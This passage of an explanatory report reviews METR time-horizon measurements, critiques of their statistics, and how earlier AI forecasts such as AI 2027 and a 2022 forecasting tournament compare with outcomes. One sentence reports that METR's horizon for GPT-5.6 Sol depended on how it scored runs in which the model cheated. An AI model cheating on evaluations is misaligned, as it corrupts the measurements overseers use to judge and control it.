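METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing it with a flexible curve, shared by all AIs, whose shape they fitted to data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

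The curve rises almost in a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs, however long they take people. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on unseen data by dividing the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitting on four groups and predicting the fifth. Both models beat the baseline, a version of METR's method with a single steepness for all AIs, on all 12 measures of accuracy. That baseline had already predicted better than METR's standard version. Most of the gain over the baseline came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The different methods give almost the same answer for the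 strongest AIs.

The leading models passed through the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1 at the end of 2024, with a horizon of about 40 minutes. If small gains in ability produced large gains in horizon in that period, the acceleration that marks the break could be an artefact of the scale.

Another of their results makes this unlikely. Their method gives each AI an ability score before converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores explain 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its horizons behave much like ability scores expressed in hours. A bend in METR's line is therefore also a bend in measured ability. Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" and write that "we do not challenge it here".

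Their finding is more a reason for caution about extrapolating the trend. A linear relationship between human time and difficulty for tasks of up to 30 hours may not hold for tasks that take a month. If difficulty flattens again, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if it steepens, they could stall while AIs keep improving. AI 2027's argument that long tasks need few additional skills amounts to a claim that difficulty flattens.

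### Running out of long tasks

All these analyses rely on the same limited data for long tasks. The expanded set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people completed only five of them under timed conditions, so METR estimates the times for the rest. Across the whole set, 29% of tasks lack valid human timings. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. It expects that it has overestimated most of the longest tasks, because the highest values in noisy data are usually too high.

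The shortage already existed in the original task set. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a forum post, notes that leading models spent 2025 moving through the range from one to four hours, where that set had just 14 tasks. Running an AI eight times on one task gives much weaker evidence than running it once on each of eight tasks, because results on the same task tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of repeated runs on a task agreed completely, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

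Some critics object to the human times altogether. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on contrived tasks. A bias that made every task look three times as long as it is would triple all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged. The bias would affect the trend only if it varied with task length, and the heavy use of estimates for long tasks could well make it do so.

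Unrealistic tasks might distort the trend in a similar way. Naam compared horizons projected from capability indices with success rates that OpenAI and Google published for real work by their own staff. At 80% reliability, he put the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The projections were 33 and 41 times longer. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October 2026. These figures include his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks, and four months is a short period. If the gap is widening, METR's doubling time doesn't carry over to ordinary research work.

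METR warns that its task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In August 2026 the newest model on its tracker was still Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which is between one and two years of progress at the rates measured since 2023.

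## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. A fair check needs a prediction for a specific date, a stated probability, and a measure that stays the same until that date. It also needs a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the old trend will continue, because a forecaster who can't beat that baseline has added nothing to it.

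Many published forecasts don't state a probability. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them a year later. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Whether that is good depends on how likely the predicted events seemed beforehand, since someone who predicted only near-certainties could score 95% and tell readers very little.

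When forecasters give probabilities, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

### METR's 2025 trend line

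METR's original doubling time of 207 days can be checked against a later measurement. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, which is 346 days later. The line therefore gives

60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes

METR measured 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. This was 3.8 times the forecast, or 1.9 doublings above it. At 207 days per doubling, the trend line would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027.

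Both measurements are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an interval of 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting the trend line from each end of that interval gives a forecast of 1.7 to 5.6 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, as Lee reported it, was 5 to 66 hours. The two ranges overlap only from 5 to 5.6 hours, so the forecast could be right only if METR underestimated the older model's time horizon and overestimated the newer one's, both by nearly as much as its intervals allow.

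METR also changed its method between the two dates. It fitted the 207-day line to results on its original tasks, but tested Opus 4.6 on the expanded set, with different software to run the tests and a corrected fitting program. The original tasks allow a closer comparison for models released in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on those tasks, so the line starts there.

| Model | Release | Line's forecast | METR's measurement (95% interval) |
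|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 min | 94 min (48–165) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88 min | 109 min (48–235) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 97 min | 138 min (68–281) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November 2025 | 137 min | 173 min (81–411) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 140 min | 289 min (110–1,268) |

On its own tasks, the trend line was too low every time, but the results always fell within the interval. The line looks much worse against Opus 4.6. The new tasks could explain part of the larger miss, although they raised Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11%.

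Uncertainty about the method probably doesn't explain why the line's forecast was too low. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable success curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR also can't rule out that errors in the human completion times have inflated those horizons, and that the true values are 60% lower. A 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, still well above the forecast of 3.2 hours.

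The trend line was more accurate than a forecast of no change from 60 minutes, which would have missed by 3.6 doublings, nearly twice the line's error. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), METR's original report also noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months, based on six data points. Those rates give forecasts of 14 hours and 4.8 hours for Opus 4.6, whose measured time horizon was 12 hours. METR's tentative estimate was therefore more accurate than its main result. METR gave no probability for either rate, so we can't say how much the outcome should have surprised it.

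*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* (2026), a forum post, argues that the intervals around individual models' scores are too wide to show trends over short periods. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was plainly more capable, yet their intervals overlap substantially. The objection is fair for comparisons between neighbouring models, but it is weaker here because the later measurements all fell on the same side of the line.

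A METR researcher who works with these measurements daily also underestimated AI progress. The researcher published forecasts in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

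### How the AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves

AI 2027 is harder to score because it describes a single course of events and gives no probabilities for the details. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, instead compared its pace with actual progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) reported that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

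A pace of 1 means that events happened as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they happened half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. The scenario had predicted $500 billion in June, so the rise took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

The overall grade depends on how the group averages such results. Averaging all 15 predictions gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred to combine the results within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58–66%. It argued that the seven predictions about computing power would otherwise dominate, although they are less informative than direct measures of capability. That is a good reason, but the highest and lowest figures are 26 points apart.

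Several of the scenario's predictions were roughly right. OpenAI's annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that coding agents would act more like employees and that personal assistants would struggle to find users. The group that published it judged both predictions largely correct, but admitted that some of the scenario's other descriptions were already true at publication.

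The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario but only reached 74.5% in reality. AI also sped up software research less than expected, which the group now thinks is largely because it overestimated the speed-up at the start. The lead between the top American companies was at most two months, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

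In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% and used 75% as a working figure. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the group had also changed what it graded. It removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, among them the missed prediction for SWE-bench Verified. It also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget because it lacked data, and it graded AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models.

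The worst result in the new grading was for public salience, a measure of how much the public worries about AI, which had shown no progress in the chosen survey. The group wondered whether it should have picked a different measure. In the comments under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forum copy of the update, one of the forecasters suggested that they perhaps should have excluded the category. Public attention doesn't change how fast AI capabilities advance, so leaving it out makes sense for a forecast of capabilities. But the forecaster suggested this after the prediction had missed, and noted that excluding the category would have produced earlier dates.

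The main weakness of grading one's own forecasts is that the graders already know which way each choice will move the result, even if the choice is reasonable. The AI Futures Project reduced this risk by publishing its predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, and its first headline figure used the less flattering average. The project also uses the grade in its forecasts, which gives it another reason to care about the result. Kokotajlo calculates that a pace of 75% would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, while 60% would delay it until early 2028.

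Graders who did not make a forecast still have to decide what counts as a success. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) examines a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted AGI by 2027. The grader rated three claims as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as wrong. The last was that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, which the grader rated wrong because Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. The grader also did not count AI revenue as a success, because it was growing more slowly than Aschenbrenner had sketched. AI 2027's grades could easily give the opposite impression, since revenue was one of that scenario's best results.

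### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts stated as probabilities allow a much better test. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

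Four of these concerned AI performance. They covered scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long passages), and the year AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
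| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and domain experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they had not simply underestimated technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

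Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was in large part because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

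The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individual forecasts. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. This gives some support to simple trend extrapolation, though the evidence comes mostly from subjects that change more steadily than AI.

### A panel overtaken in three weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3 hours.

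A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months would mean a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's original trend. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Nearly nine-tenths of the rise, counted in doublings, had therefore appeared in under three weeks.

AI did not progress that much in those weeks. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and had been using it internally since February, so part of the panel's error was underestimating a system that already existed.

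The forecast could still turn out to be about right only because METR has had trouble measuring anything stronger than Mythos Preview. If no later result is reliable enough to count, the recorded figure at the end of the year will be just below the experts' median, however capable the newest systems are. Using a fixed measure can prevent forecasters from changing the target, but the measure has to remain usable until the forecast date.

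The panel's longer-range forecasts imply a marked slowdown. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. Their median forecasts for AGI were 2047 and 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

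Forecasters who already expect fast progress don't make the same errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents. Most had junior experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The first five rows of the table show the best benchmark scores, and the starting figures include o3 results where the survey gave them.

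| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

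The median forecasts beat a no-change rule on all five benchmarks, although only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. A better starting figure was $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. With only three questions, the result could easily be bad luck. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

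### Why dates can move later while scores rise

Scores rose on every benchmark in that survey during 2025, but the AI Futures Project writes that its timelines got longer over the year. Rising scores are a reason to forecast an earlier date only if they rise faster than the forecaster expected. A forecaster who expected a score to rise from 72% to 88%, and saw it reach 81%, would have a reason to choose a later date.

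A date can also move because the forecaster changes what has to happen first. If new evidence suggests that strong test scores help real programmers less than expected, the forecaster will expect the milestone to require more progress on the test. In 2026, the group's dates moved earlier again. A series of such dates therefore reflects surprises and changes of mind more than the level of AI ability.

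### Too slow in some places, too fast in others

Some forecasts overestimated progress and others underestimated it, even within a single set. In the next table, "too slow" means that forecasters expected less progress than occurred.

| Forecast | AI's performance on tests | Effects outside the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Too slow on all four AI questions | Too early to compare |
| METR's 207-day line | Too slow | Not covered |
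| Survey about 2025 | Too slow on hacking and computer use, close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too fast on SWE-bench Verified | Too slow on revenue, too fast on public concern |
| AI 2027 | Too fast on SWE-bench Verified, close on time horizons | Slightly too slow on revenue, too fast on valuation, public concern and help with research |
| 2026 expert panel | Probably too slow | Too early to compare |

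Forecasters have more often underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how quickly its wider effects would appear. AI 2027 expected the Chinese government to consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project says does not seem to have happened. Revenue is a clear exception, since even people who were unusually optimistic about AI expected far too little.

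This pattern probably arises because better models directly raise benchmark scores, whereas public opinion and government policy depend on many other things. Forecasters also have shorter and poorer records of wider effects to extrapolate from. Revenue resembles a benchmark because companies track it closely and customers can start paying as soon as a model is useful.

### Correlated results and lucky models

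A forecasting score overstates the evidence if its questions depend on the same events. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. If that one fact explains them all, they are closer to a single result, and the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

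Even without this problem, small samples make forecasts hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a good design, with an easier task given an 80% chance and a harder one given a 20% chance in each of five categories. But if the 80% estimates were exactly right, three or fewer of the five easier tasks would be completed about a quarter of the time, and all five about a third of the time. A poor or perfect result on five questions is therefore only weak evidence of how good the forecaster's judgement is.

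A correct forecast can also come from a faulty model. By the AI Futures Project's first grading, 80% time horizons had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of its April 2025 model. That model contained the coding error that titotal's critique exposed, and the group has since replaced it. The run was also one of those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario required, rather than the model's typical forecast. Horizons had moved at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph that the group originally circulated. Over less than a year, a steady doubling time of about four months would have given a similar forecast to the central run without any of the assumptions that made AI 2027 controversial.

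A failed forecast is sometimes more informative than a successful one. For example, a single AI model's result was enough to reject the logistic curve fitted to METR's data. Most forecasts of advanced AI don't rule out such specific near-term results.

Near-term accuracy is also little guide to who is right about the long term. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk from AI or other threats by 2100. In the survey about 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.
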